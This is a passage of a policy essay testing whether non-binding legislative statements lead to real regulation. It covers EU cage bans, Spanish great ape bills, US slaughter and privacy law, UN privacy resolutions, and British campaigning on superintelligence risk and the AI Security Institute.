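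Meanwhile, the Commission kept renewing the promise. In March 2025 the commissioner for animal welfare, Olivér Várhelyi, said he would phase out cages one sector at a time (Agence Europe's *European Commission commits to presenting proposals by 2026*). The Commission then left the cage ban out of its 2026 work programme, an omission the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy criticised in *So much for having a dedicated Animal Welfare Commissioner*. In July 2026 the Commission promised a proposal on hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and another on pigs by July 2027, with nothing for ducks or rabbits (Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026)). A leaked plan would give egg producers twelve years to adapt, which could keep hens in cages until 2040 (FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026)), nineteen years after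 the Parliament's vote.

The EU's General Court ruled on November 25, 2026, that the Commission had broken the law on citizens' initiatives by failing to publish a new timetable. Courts rarely enforce any part of a political promise, and this ruling enforced only a small part. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the duty lasts only while the Commission still intends to act. The Commission could therefore end it by abandoning the ban. The institute also worries that the Commission will respond to the ruling by avoiding dates when it answers petitions, which would make its promises vaguer.

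By late November 2026 the Commission had still not proposed a law, let alone one with new inspectors or money. End the Cage Age was the most successful petition of its kind, the only one whose demands the Commission had promised to meet in full. The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, sued and kept lobbying, so the delay does not look like Edelman's quiescence. The promise gave them something to sue over, but the Commission still controlled whether there would be a bill.

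### Spain's great apes

On June 25, 2008, the environment committee of the lower house of the Spanish parliament approved a resolution on chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. It urged the government to support the Great Ape Project, which campaigns for apes' rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture. It also urged the government to ban experiments on apes, trade in them and their use in shows. The conservative Popular Party had tried to delete the first two points, according to the official record (Congreso de los Diputados, 2008). Mandavilli (2008) reported in *Spain gives great apes legal rights* that the resolution would probably become law by June 2009.

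Some of what the committee wanted came about, but not through the resolution. The EU banned most experiments on great apes in 2010, and Spain had to apply that ban. In 2023, a Spanish animal welfare law banned wild animals in circuses. Neither measure gave apes the separate legal status that had made the resolution famous.

The 2023 law did add a requirement that the government present a great apes bill within three months of the law taking effect, which meant by the end of that year. The government missed this deadline too, although it was set in statute. Gobierno de España (2025) explained that a caretaker government was in office when the law took effect and had no power to introduce such bills. That is a fair excuse for 2023, but the new government did not consult the public until July 2024, and the text was still a draft in June 2025. In October 2025, the ministry announced a "Jane Goodall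 Law", named after the primatologist (AnimaNaturalis' *Spain advances pioneering 'Jane Goodall Law' to grant rights to Great Apes* (2025)).

The left-wing party Podemos introduced its own bill in May 2026. Congreso de los Diputados' *Proposición de Ley de grandes simios* (2026) would have banned breeding apes in captivity and nearly all trade in them, and would have created a public register, an advisory committee, inspections and penalties. On paper, it would have added more regulatory capacity than the British Act. But parliament dissolved for an election on November 29, and 309 pending bills lapsed, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). Qué!'s *El adelanto electoral del 29N tumba la agenda verde* (2026) reports that the great apes bill was among them. Its supporters will have to start again in the new parliament.

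Another Spanish resolution was more successful. In 2017 the lower house unanimously urged the government to stop treating animals as mere things in civil law, and parliament changed the law in December 2021 (Brull, 2025, *Comentario al futuro anteproyecto de Ley de Grandes Simios*). The new law recognises animals as sentient and has practical effects, such as letting judges consider a pet's welfare in a divorce. It needed no new agency because existing courts could apply it. The unanimous vote and the lack of an industry with much to lose probably explain its success better than the resolution's wording does, though the change still took almost five years.

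### Humane slaughter in the United States

Legislators can also use a symbolic statement to ask for enforcement of a law that has existed for decades. Since 1958, American law has required slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs and other livestock, but not poultry, insensible to pain before killing them. In a farm law of May 2002, Congress included a sense-of-Congress provision that the Secretary of Agriculture should "fully enforce" the 1958 Act, track violations and report on them every year. The provision gave slaughterhouses no new duties. It asked for regulatory capacity, so its success should be measured by staff, money and records.

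Staff and money did increase, but this began before the provision. In April 2001 *The Washington Post* described plants where workers cut up cattle that were still conscious. Within months Congress had provided an extra $1 million for enforcement, partly through the efforts of Robert Byrd, the senator who had co-sponsored the Kyoto resolution. The department used it to hire 17 veterinary specialists. In early 2003 Congress provided $5 million more and required at least 50 additional full-time positions for this work. The provision may have helped supporters obtain the second sum, but the money and the hiring requirement came from binding spending laws. The newspaper report is a plausible cause of both the provision and the two funding increases.

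The records of violations are less informative. In January 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that they were too incomplete and inconsistent to show how often plants broke the law. Even complete and consistent records would have been ambiguous, because a rise in recorded violations could mean either that plants were treating animals more cruelly or that more inspectors were watching.

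In 2010 the same auditors surveyed inspectors and found that they still enforced the law inconsistently. In 2008 an undercover video had shown workers at a Californian plant abusing cows too weak to stand, even though government inspectors worked there. Suspensions of plants rose sharply after the video, a clearer change than any that followed the provision.

The 2002 farm law also appears to have substituted a study for regulation. Both chambers had voted to stop the sale of animals too sick or injured to stand, but the negotiators who wrote the final text replaced the ban with an order to study the problem. The study did not prompt the department's later ban on such cattle in the human food supply, which came at the end of 2003, after officials found the first American case of mad cow disease.

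### The dog and cat meat ban

On September 12, 2018, the House of Representatives adopted a resolution urging China, South Korea, Vietnam and other countries to outlaw the trade in dog and cat meat. On December 20, President Trump signed a farm law that banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food in the United States. The binding ban came only fourteen weeks after the symbolic statement, which might seem to be excellent evidence for the precursor hypothesis.

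But Representative Alcee Hastings introduced a bill for the American ban in March 2017, about three months before he introduced the resolution. A House committee added the ban to the farm bill in April 2018. The House passed the resolution that September, on the same day as a separate bill containing the ban. The same sponsor and campaign produced both texts, so the resolution is best seen as a by-product of that campaign.

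The two texts also differed in scope. The resolution was about other countries, while the ban was domestic, though supporters presented it as a way for the United States to set an example. If the aim was to influence other countries, the more relevant result is South Korea's ban on the dog meat trade, passed in January 2024. But by then many more South Koreans kept dogs as pets, few still ate them, and the president's wife had campaigned for a ban. Earlier House resolutions against a dog meat festival in the Chinese city of Yulin never came to a vote.

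The American ban was easy to pass because it burdened hardly anyone. Most states had no specific law against the practice, but there was no dog meat industry to object. Congress set a maximum fine of $5,000, exempted Native American religious ceremonies, and created no new agency or inspectors.

Horses are a useful comparison because many Americans also regard them as companions. For years, members of Congress had been introducing bills to ban slaughtering horses for food and exporting them for that purpose. Dealers were still sending tens of thousands of horses a year to slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico, and some livestock and farm groups fought the bills. Congress left the horse ban out of the 2018 farm law but continued to withhold money for inspecting horse slaughterhouses. This kept the slaughterhouses closed in the United States but did not stop the exports.

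## Privacy: from principles to enforceable rights

In the 1970s, experts in Europe and the United States arrived at nearly the same principles for handling computerised records about people. For example, organisations should not keep such records secretly, and people should be able to see and correct their own. European governments turned these principles into duties for companies as well as public bodies, while the US Congress imposed them only on federal agencies. Because the principles were so similar, their wording cannot explain that difference. Many of the early statements came from ministers or expert committees, so they are legislative acknowledgments only in a loose sense.

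### The Council of Europe and the first national laws

In 1968, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked governments to find out whether existing law protected privacy against modern technology. A study found that it did not, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981). The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, responded with resolutions on private data banks in 1973 and public data banks in 1974.

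The first of these, the Council of Europe's *Resolution (73) 22 on the Protection of the Privacy of Individuals* (1973), sets out ten principles, including that organisations should keep information accurate, obtain it fairly and use it only for the purpose they stored it for. Ministers recommended that governments take "all steps which they consider necessary" to apply the principles, so a government could choose a voluntary code or decide that no action was needed.

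| Date | Law or statement |
|---|---|
| October 1970 | Hesse, a West German state, passes the first data protection law |
| May 1973 | Sweden passes the first national law |
| September 1973 | Resolution on private data banks |
| September 1974 | Resolution on public data banks |
| January 1977 | West German federal law |
| January 1978 | French law |
| June 1978 | Danish and Norwegian laws |
| October 1978 | Austrian law |
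| March 1979 | Luxembourg law |

The Council of Europe reports that seven member states enacted general laws within five years of the second resolution. However, its list includes Sweden, which passed its law before either resolution. The resolutions can't have prompted West Germany's bill either, because the government had introduced it by the end of September 1973. In France, the main impetus was a scandal in March 1974, when *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link government files on citizens.

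The ministers were partly reacting to national laws, since they wrote in 1973 that they wanted to prevent "further divergencies" between those laws. The resolutions probably did more to make the later laws similar than to bring them about. They also left out the most important part of those laws, the supervisory authority. None of the ten principles of 1973 calls for one, but every national law gave one a role. Sweden's new Data Inspection Board, for instance, could refuse an organisation permission to keep a computerised register.

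The resolutions have a better claim to be precursors of a treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature in January 1981. In 1972 the experts drafting the resolutions said that a binding international agreement should follow once countries had passed laws based on them. Governments ordered work on the treaty in 1976, and its drafters started from the principles in the resolutions. There is evidence that officials planned the binding text as the next step, as there is for the 1992 animal welfare declaration, which a British minister wanted to "build on".

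Trade gave governments another reason to want a treaty. Some countries had begun to require a licence to send personal data abroad, because they feared companies would move their files to "data havens" with weak laws. Under the treaty's main rule on transfers, members should not impose special controls on data going to one another.

Convention 108 took effect in 1985 but created little regulatory capacity. It did not require countries to have an independent supervisory authority until governments added a protocol in 2001. Spain ratified the convention in 1984 but passed no data protection law until 1992. In 1980 the Assembly also recommended that governments study adding data protection to the European Convention on Human Rights, but they never added it.

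### Fifteen years of requests for a directive

*Directive 95/46/EC* (2019), a chapter in a history of data protection, reports that the European Parliament, part of what is now the EU, called for a directive in 1975 and repeated its call for legislation in 1976, 1979 and 1982. The Commission proposed nothing, preferring to wait for Convention 108 and then to urge countries to ratify it.

In 1979 the European Parliament told the Commission to prepare a directive that would harmonise national laws at the highest level of protection. Three years later, in its *Entschließung zum Schutz der Rechte des Einzelnen* (1982), it said only that a directive was worth considering, particularly if Convention 108 proved inadequate. It also regretted that five of the ten member states had not even signed the convention. This binding treaty, rather than a symbolic statement, seems to have substituted for a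 stronger law, because it gave the Commission a reason to put one off.

The Commission proposed a directive in September 1990, fifteen years after the Parliament's first request. At the time, it was trying to complete a single European market by 1992, and differing national privacy laws were an obstacle.

National data protection authorities made those differences harder to ignore. In 1989 the French authority required Fiat to sign a contract promising to follow French standards before its French subsidiary could send staff records to Italy, which had no data protection law. Newman (2008), in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, argues that the authorities were the main force behind the directive, which the Commission, powerful member states and industry had resisted. The authorities had expertise, legal powers and contacts with one another. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations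 Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, summarises Newman as arguing that they threatened to block data flows between European countries unless the EU adopted stronger protection.

This explains the timing better than the Parliament's resolutions do, since the Commission had ignored those for years. The Parliament had more influence once there was a bill to amend. It proposed more than 100 changes in 1992, and the Commission issued a revised text six months later. Opponents in the Council then delayed the directive for over two years, until it passed in October 1995.

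The directive included several protections that the Parliament had listed in 1982, such as rights to see and correct records and compensation for harm. These were already common in national laws, so they are weak evidence that the resolution influenced the directive. The directive also required every member state to have an independent authority with powers to investigate and intervene. In effect, regulators that national laws had created in the 1970s helped to establish similar regulators across the EU.

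### The 2011 resolution and the General Data Protection Regulation

The Commission seemed to answer the Parliament's next major request much faster. In *Comprehensive approach on personal data protection in the European Union*, adopted on July 6, 2011, members of the Parliament asked for uniform rules at the highest level of protection. They also wanted companies to report data breaches, a "right to be forgotten" and severe penalties. The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) less than seven months later, on January 25, 2012, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Regulation (EU) 2016/679 (GDPR) introducing data protection requirements*.

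But the Commission was already preparing the law. As Van Bael & Bellis' *European Parliament Adopts Resolution on Reform of Data Protection Directive* notes, members were responding to a plan the Commission had published in November 2010. That plan already included breach reports and the right to be forgotten. On the day of the vote, a press release from the Greens/EFA group, *Data protection* (2011), said a legislative proposal was due at the end of the year. The resolution was therefore largely a by-product of a reform already under way, though it did show the Commission that a strict proposal would have support in Parliament.

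The next stage was an unusually good test of whether a resolution commits the people who pass it, because the same members who had asked for the highest level of protection in 2011 were now considering a binding text. Technology companies were lobbying them heavily. Facebook's team included a former member of the Parliament, and Google's included a former Commission official. Rossi reports that the lobbyists were persuading the Parliament to weaken the proposal. By early June 2013, the justice commissioner was insisting only that protection must not fall below the level of the 1995 directive.

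That month, newspapers began publishing documents about American mass surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries and found that the revelations tripled coverage of internet privacy. In March 2014 the Parliament approved a strong version of the regulation. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Parliament voted for up to 5 percent. The final law, adopted in April 2016, allows up to 4 percent.

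Rossi's explanation relies heavily on timing. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, had published a strict draft in January 2013, so the Parliament might have settled on something fairly strong without Snowden. Still, the progress lobbyists made in the two years after the 2011 resolution suggests that it had not firmly committed its supporters.

The GDPR gives national authorities the power to demand information from companies and to fine them. The 1995 directive had already required every member country to have such an authority. A resolution that the European Parliament passed in March 2014, on the same day it voted for its version of the GDPR, had less effect. In it, members called for the immediate suspension of Safe Harbour, an arrangement that let American companies receive Europeans' data if they promised to follow certain principles. The Commission kept the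 arrangement until the European Court of Justice struck it down in 2015.

### The Privacy Act and the companies it left out

American experts asked for a law covering companies around the time of the Council of Europe's first resolution. In July 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published five principles, which became known as fair information practices. The principles banned secret record systems, gave people access to their records, and required consent for new uses of information, a way to correct errors, and precautions against misuse. The committee wanted Congress to impose them on all automated systems of personal records, public or private, with civil and criminal penalties and a right to sue.

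Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which put versions of the principles into law for federal agencies. This closely matched half of what the committee had requested. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill also included the other half. It would have covered state and local governments and other organisations, under a Federal Privacy Board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Privacy Act*.

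The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) explains why Ervin's colleagues removed companies from his privacy bill. Business representatives objected that the rules would raise prices for consumers and that an existing law already covered credit reports. The senators also thought they lacked the time and evidence to write rules for so many industries. Alan Westin, a leading privacy scholar, supported a law covering government but warned against trying to regulate "tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind". The American Civil Liberties Union disagreed, pointing out that the five largest credit-reporting companies held files on 54 million people.

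The Watergate scandal also led Congress to focus on government. Investigators had uncovered burglary, wiretapping and the misuse of official files by people working for President Nixon, who resigned in August 1974. Congress's two main concerns were illegal surveillance by federal agencies and the government's growing use of computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*. A civil liberties witness called Watergate the "symbolic catalyst" for the surge of interest in privacy.

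Watergate is only part of the explanation. The advisory committee had finished its work before the scandal reached its height, and senators had spent years investigating other abuses, such as Army agents taking notes on political dissenters in churches and classrooms. The scandal probably made a privacy law covering federal agencies easier to pass that year but did little for one covering companies, whose records had not been central to it.

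Ervin's bill also lost most of its regulatory power. It would originally have created a board that could order organisations to stop breaking the rules. The Senate committee replaced the board with a commission that could investigate but not give orders. President Ford opposed a permanent commission, and the final Act created only a temporary one to study the subject. People whose rights an agency violated mostly had to sue it themselves.

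Congress recognised in the Act's opening findings that the misuse of information systems endangered people's chances of getting jobs, insurance and credit. Companies make most of those decisions, so the acknowledgment was broader than the duties that followed it.

### A study in place of a law

The Senate committee expected its commission to make many of the more than 100 privacy bills before Congress unnecessary "by inducing agencies and industries to adopt their own fair information practices". Such evidence that legislators planned for voluntary action to replace law is rare. In 1971, however, the law professor Arthur Miller had told senators that standards for federal systems would eventually have to apply to some systems outside government.

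The temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission published *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* in July 1977. The report recommended binding rules for companies, including rights for people to see their insurance and medical records. But the commission wanted separate rules for each industry, which individuals would enforce mainly through the courts. It considered this cheaper than "an ambitious new regulatory approach".

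Relyea (2005) writes that Congress did not implement the commission's recommendations. That is broadly true, although in 1978 Congress did restrict federal access to bank records, addressing a gap the commission had highlighted. The new duties again fell mainly on the government.

The study resembles the one that replaced a ban on selling sick animals in the 2002 farm law. But it probably did not prevent a general privacy law in 1974. Ervin's own committee would not support one, Ford wanted a narrower bill, and Ervin was about to retire. The delay may still have made later regulation more expensive, since Westin told senators that computer systems built before Congress set standards would be extremely expensive to change afterwards.

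### Voluntary principles in the United States

In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted privacy guidelines with eight principles similar to the American and European ones. Governments were meant to apply them to public and private organisations but could rely partly on self-regulation. The Reagan administration encouraged companies to endorse the guidelines, and roughly 180 American companies and trade associations did, but Congress passed no general law to enforce them.

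Other countries used the same guidelines as a basis for legislation. Australia cited them in its Privacy Act of 1988, which first covered federal agencies and was extended to much of the private sector in 2000. New Zealand cited them in a 1993 law that covered both sectors and created a commissioner to oversee it. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, finds that these principles are the policy basis for many national privacy laws. The guidelines evidently did not in themselves prevent legislation, so if they had that effect in the United States, it was because of how American companies and officials used them.

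The best evidence of such a use comes from the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was considering whether to ask Congress for an internet privacy law. Companies responded with privacy codes and seals of approval. In July 1999 the FTC told Congress that legislation was "not appropriate at this time", largely because it wanted to give self-regulation a chance.

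In *Many Failures*, the blogger Dissent (2011) describes a report by the privacy researchers Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon on these efforts at self-regulation, which industry had promoted as the solution to consumers' privacy problems. Gellman and Dixon concluded that most of the programmes failed, and several closed within a few years, after the threat of legislation had receded. Gersen and Posner's theory would predict this of companies that changed their behaviour only because they expected a law.

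However, the FTC lost faith in voluntary codes in May 2000 and asked Congress for a law, but Congress still did not pass one. If the codes had been the only obstacle, the FTC's request should have made a difference. The agency withdrew it under a new chairman in October 2001, so Congress had only seventeen months to act on it. Congress's inaction still supports the view that a general law never had the votes. Experiments on voluntary action by firms have found mixed effects on public support for regulation, which also makes it unlikely that the codes had pacified voters.

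Foreign pressure might have persuaded enough legislators to pass a privacy statute. The EU's 1995 directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which threatened American companies. But the United States and the EU negotiated Safe Harbour in 2000 instead. Companies could choose whether to join, and the FTC could act against those that broke their promises. Safe Harbour is more likely than the OECD guidelines to have substituted for a statute, because it removed a specific commercial reason for American companies to accept one.

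### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

In February 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a list of seven principles with no legal force, and asked Congress to enact them. In the meantime, the Commerce Department would bring companies and consumer groups together to write codes of conduct, which the FTC could enforce against companies that adopted them.

The talks produced a code on privacy notices in mobile apps in 2013 and guidelines on drones and facial recognition in 2016. Consumer groups walked out of the facial recognition talks in June 2015. They said industry representatives would not accept even a rule requiring companies to get permission before using the technology to identify a stranger on the street. The administration released a draft bill in February 2015, three years after announcing the principles. Privacy groups thought it was too weak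 and companies thought it was too burdensome. It never came to a vote.

The codes were a poor replacement for a law, but there is little evidence that they prevented one. Republicans controlled the House throughout those years and had little interest in a new regulatory law from Obama, and the campaigners who walked out had clearly not been reassured. The codes did take up campaigners' time, and they gave the administration something to show while it delayed its bill.

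Later bills failed for reasons that had little to do with voluntary principles. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have imposed general duties on companies, but the bill never reached the floor. A leading Democratic senator thought its enforcement provisions were too weak, and California politicians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. A dispute over local rules had also slowed the genetic engineering bills of 1977.

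By the start of 2026, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law for companies. Federal law has separate statutes for subjects such as credit reports and video rental records, an arrangement that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* calls the "sectoral approach". The FTC can also take action against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries.

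At least nineteen states now have broad consumer privacy laws, including Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island, whose laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Decades of agreed principles had not led Congress to pass such a law when California passed the first state law in June 2018. California legislators acted because a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had collected enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the ballot, and a law passed by voters would have been much harder to amend. They passed their bill within days of the deadline for withdrawing his measure.

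States differ in their capacity to enforce privacy law. In 2020, Californians voted to create a privacy agency with its own budget and the power to fine companies. Most other states leave enforcement to the attorney general, who has many other duties, and do not let consumers sue under the law. Newman found in *Protectors of Privacy* that far more countries had adopted the EU's strict rules than the self-regulatory approach of the United States. American states have since moved somewhat towards the European model.

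### The United Nations and digital privacy

Snowden's documents also led to a United Nations resolution. In July 2013 German ministers proposed adding a protocol on digital privacy to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty. Germany then joined Brazil, whose president had been a target of American surveillance, in sponsoring a non-binding text instead. The United States and its allies obtained softer wording on surveillance abroad before the General Assembly adopted "The right to privacy in the digital age" without a vote on December 18, 2013.

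The resolution called on governments to review their surveillance laws and asked the UN's human rights chief for a report. It did not ask for a treaty, and the covenant already contained a binding but very general right to privacy.

In March 2015 the UN Human Rights Council created the post of special rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert who investigates complaints and reports on them. The post came with no new rule to enforce. The rapporteur is unpaid, has limited staff support, needs a government's permission for an official visit, and cannot demand documents or punish anyone. The Snowden scandal clearly prompted both the resolution and the post, but the resolution also gave the post's supporters an agreed text to build on.

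In 1990 the UN General Assembly adopted guidelines on computerised personal files that recommended independent supervision in every country, but no UN treaty or monitoring body followed. Joseph Cannataci, the first UN special rapporteur on privacy, published a draft treaty on government surveillance in 2018, but governments did not start negotiations on it. He also urged UN members to join the updated version of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which is open to countries outside Europe.

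## Catastrophic risk from AI: what acknowledgments have produced so far

A well-organised campaign in Britain has tried to get legislators to acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, but by early December 2026 the country had no law aimed at that danger. California, New York and Illinois had such laws, and accounts of the New York and Illinois laws mention no earlier resolution on the subject. On its face, this record does not favour the precursor hypothesis, although the British campaign is only two years old.

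The campaigners worry most about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at every intellectual task and that its makers might not be able to control. The American laws cover a broader set of dangers from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

### The British campaign statement

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, began approaching British legislators in December 2024. It asks them to support its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

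The wording commits signatories to less than it might seem. They only report other people's opinion on extinction, and they ask the government to keep a promise on regulation without specifying any rule. They remain free to support anything from a ban to a duty to report accidents. ControlAI did have a more specific proposal, a full draft bill that it presented to the prime minister's office.

By May 5, 2026, 125 legislators had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza, which reports that about three staff members did most of the work through more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate probably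 overstates how persuasive the meetings were, since politicians who agree to a briefing on extinction are likely more open to the idea than those who decline.

The post compares the campaign with eight others, including the one behind the 2005 climate motion, and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. It concludes that donors should give ControlAI more money. The post was written by members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They let ControlAI comment on a draft, and they declare the conflict of interest.

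The post's comparison with the climate campaign understates how much faster that campaign gained MPs' support than ControlAI did. It spreads the climate motion's 412 signatures over the three and a half years from the campaign's launch to the Climate Change Act, but all 412 MPs had signed within about eighteen months, or roughly 23 a month. ControlAI recruited about eight legislators a month, of whom only three were MPs. Its supporters made up about 7 percent of the House of Commons, compared with 64 percent for the climate motion.

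ControlAI won more signatures per lobbyist than Friends of the Earth, which had between 10 and 20 people working on Parliament by the post's estimate. ControlAI's subject was also much stranger. According to the post, the US representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign. MPs who signed in early 2025 therefore risked looking more foolish than MPs who signed a climate motion, so their signatures are stronger evidence that they were sincere. The climate motion was much more specific, however.

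### From signatures to proposals

Two peers on ControlAI's list of the statement's supporters, Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, have since pressed the issue by obtaining debates in the House of Lords, both held in January 2026. The number of signatures also attracted a little attention when the House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, mentioned ControlAI and its more than 100 parliamentary supporters in its background paper for the first debate.

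Hunt's debate was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He began by thanking ControlAI for its support, and he cited the Warnock committee on embryo research as an example of settling rules before the technology arrives (Hansard, 2026). Other peers shared his alarm but doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not regulate AI or help others to do so. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable and wanted ministers to consult on forcing companies to open their models to safety testing.

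In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, another signatory, proposed a more concrete measure, NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened essential infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the organisation worked with Sobel on the proposal, and eleven other MPs from three parties sponsored it.

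The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May. That summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel encouraged the House of Lords to take it up. At the end of November, the government still intended to pass the cyber security bill. It also announced its own amendment, but this concerned a review of whether the bill should cover government services, not a power to shut down AI.

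Sobel introduced a separate bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on September 8, 2026, under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in Britain, restrict work that leads towards them, and make violations a crime punishable by large fines or prison. It would also require ministers to seek a global ban.

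Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. Even if all of them had also signed the campaign statement, about a quarter of the statement's Westminster supporters did not sign this more demanding letter. That loss is modest compared with the Climate and Nature Bill's, where few supporters voted to keep the debate going, but signing a letter is much easier than defying a party whip.

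The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was set for November 13, but bills of this type rarely become law without government support. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome that the bill might not deliver an international agreement, but argued that it would make the government face the problem. It is therefore close to a message bill. But Sobel had also tried to amend a government bill that was likely to pass, which a politician interested only in publicity would have had less reason to do.

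Two parliamentary committees then asked for legislation. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Sobel, called for a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) lists twelve members. Four of them, including Sobel, are on ControlAI's list of supporters, so the committee's report is not fully independent of the campaign.

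The second report is better evidence that concern had spread. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Only one of the committee's eleven members is on ControlAI's list. Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of any legal power to examine models, make companies report incidents, or stop a dangerous release.

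The day after that report came out, the main chamber of the Commons was due to hold its first debate on regulating advanced AI. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, planned to use the debate to demand binding rules, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Lake had also signed the campaign statement.

### A promised law and an institute without powers

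The earliest British commitment on the subject came from the Labour Party, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto. After winning the election, the Labour government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation.

Ministers then repeatedly put the law off. In March 2025 the minister for AI told MPs that a public consultation would begin "in due course". By June, according to a *Guardian* report cited by the House of Lords Library, the government had dropped its plan for a short bill and instead planned a broader one for the next parliamentary session. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". *UK wants to lead the world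 on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

*AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), confirms that the government had introduced no such law by mid-October. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then.

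The government built up the AI Security Institute, which the previous Conservative government had launched as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit also signed a declaration recognising "issues of control" among the substantial risks of advanced AI. The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to a speech by the current AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

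This is the best argument that acknowledgments of catastrophic AI risk have built regulatory capacity. The institute can recruit people who understand frontier models and learn how to test them before any law requires testing, which should make a later law easier to write and enforce. Narayan made a related point about early nineteenth-century factory laws, which achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. But the causal link to the Bletchley declaration is weak, because ministers launched the institute at the same summit and so must have decided on it beforehand. The declaration also came from governments, not a legislature.

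The institute is also the best evidence for substitution. Rough writes that the British government concentrated on summits and testing institutions "in the absence of a new regulatory framework". Companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily, which let ministers show progress on safety without passing a law that the companies might oppose. In January 2025 the government said it intended to establish the institute by Act of Parliament, but nearly two years later the institute still had no statutory powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

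If the institute is a substitute for legislation, it has not worked in the way Edelman described. Campaigners became more active after it opened and drew arguments from its findings. Hunt quoted one of its warnings in the Lords. If the institute reassured anyone, it was ministers. They may also have delayed for unrelated reasons, such as wanting to attract investment or avoid a dispute with the Trump administration. Showing that the institute was a substitute would require evidence from inside government that officials dropped the bill because they thought voluntary testing was enough.

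The institute's warnings may yet encourage legislation. On November 29, 2026, it wrote to Burnham about growing risks, and the next day he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He was also responding to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably assisted. "We're at the tipping point," he told the MPs (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

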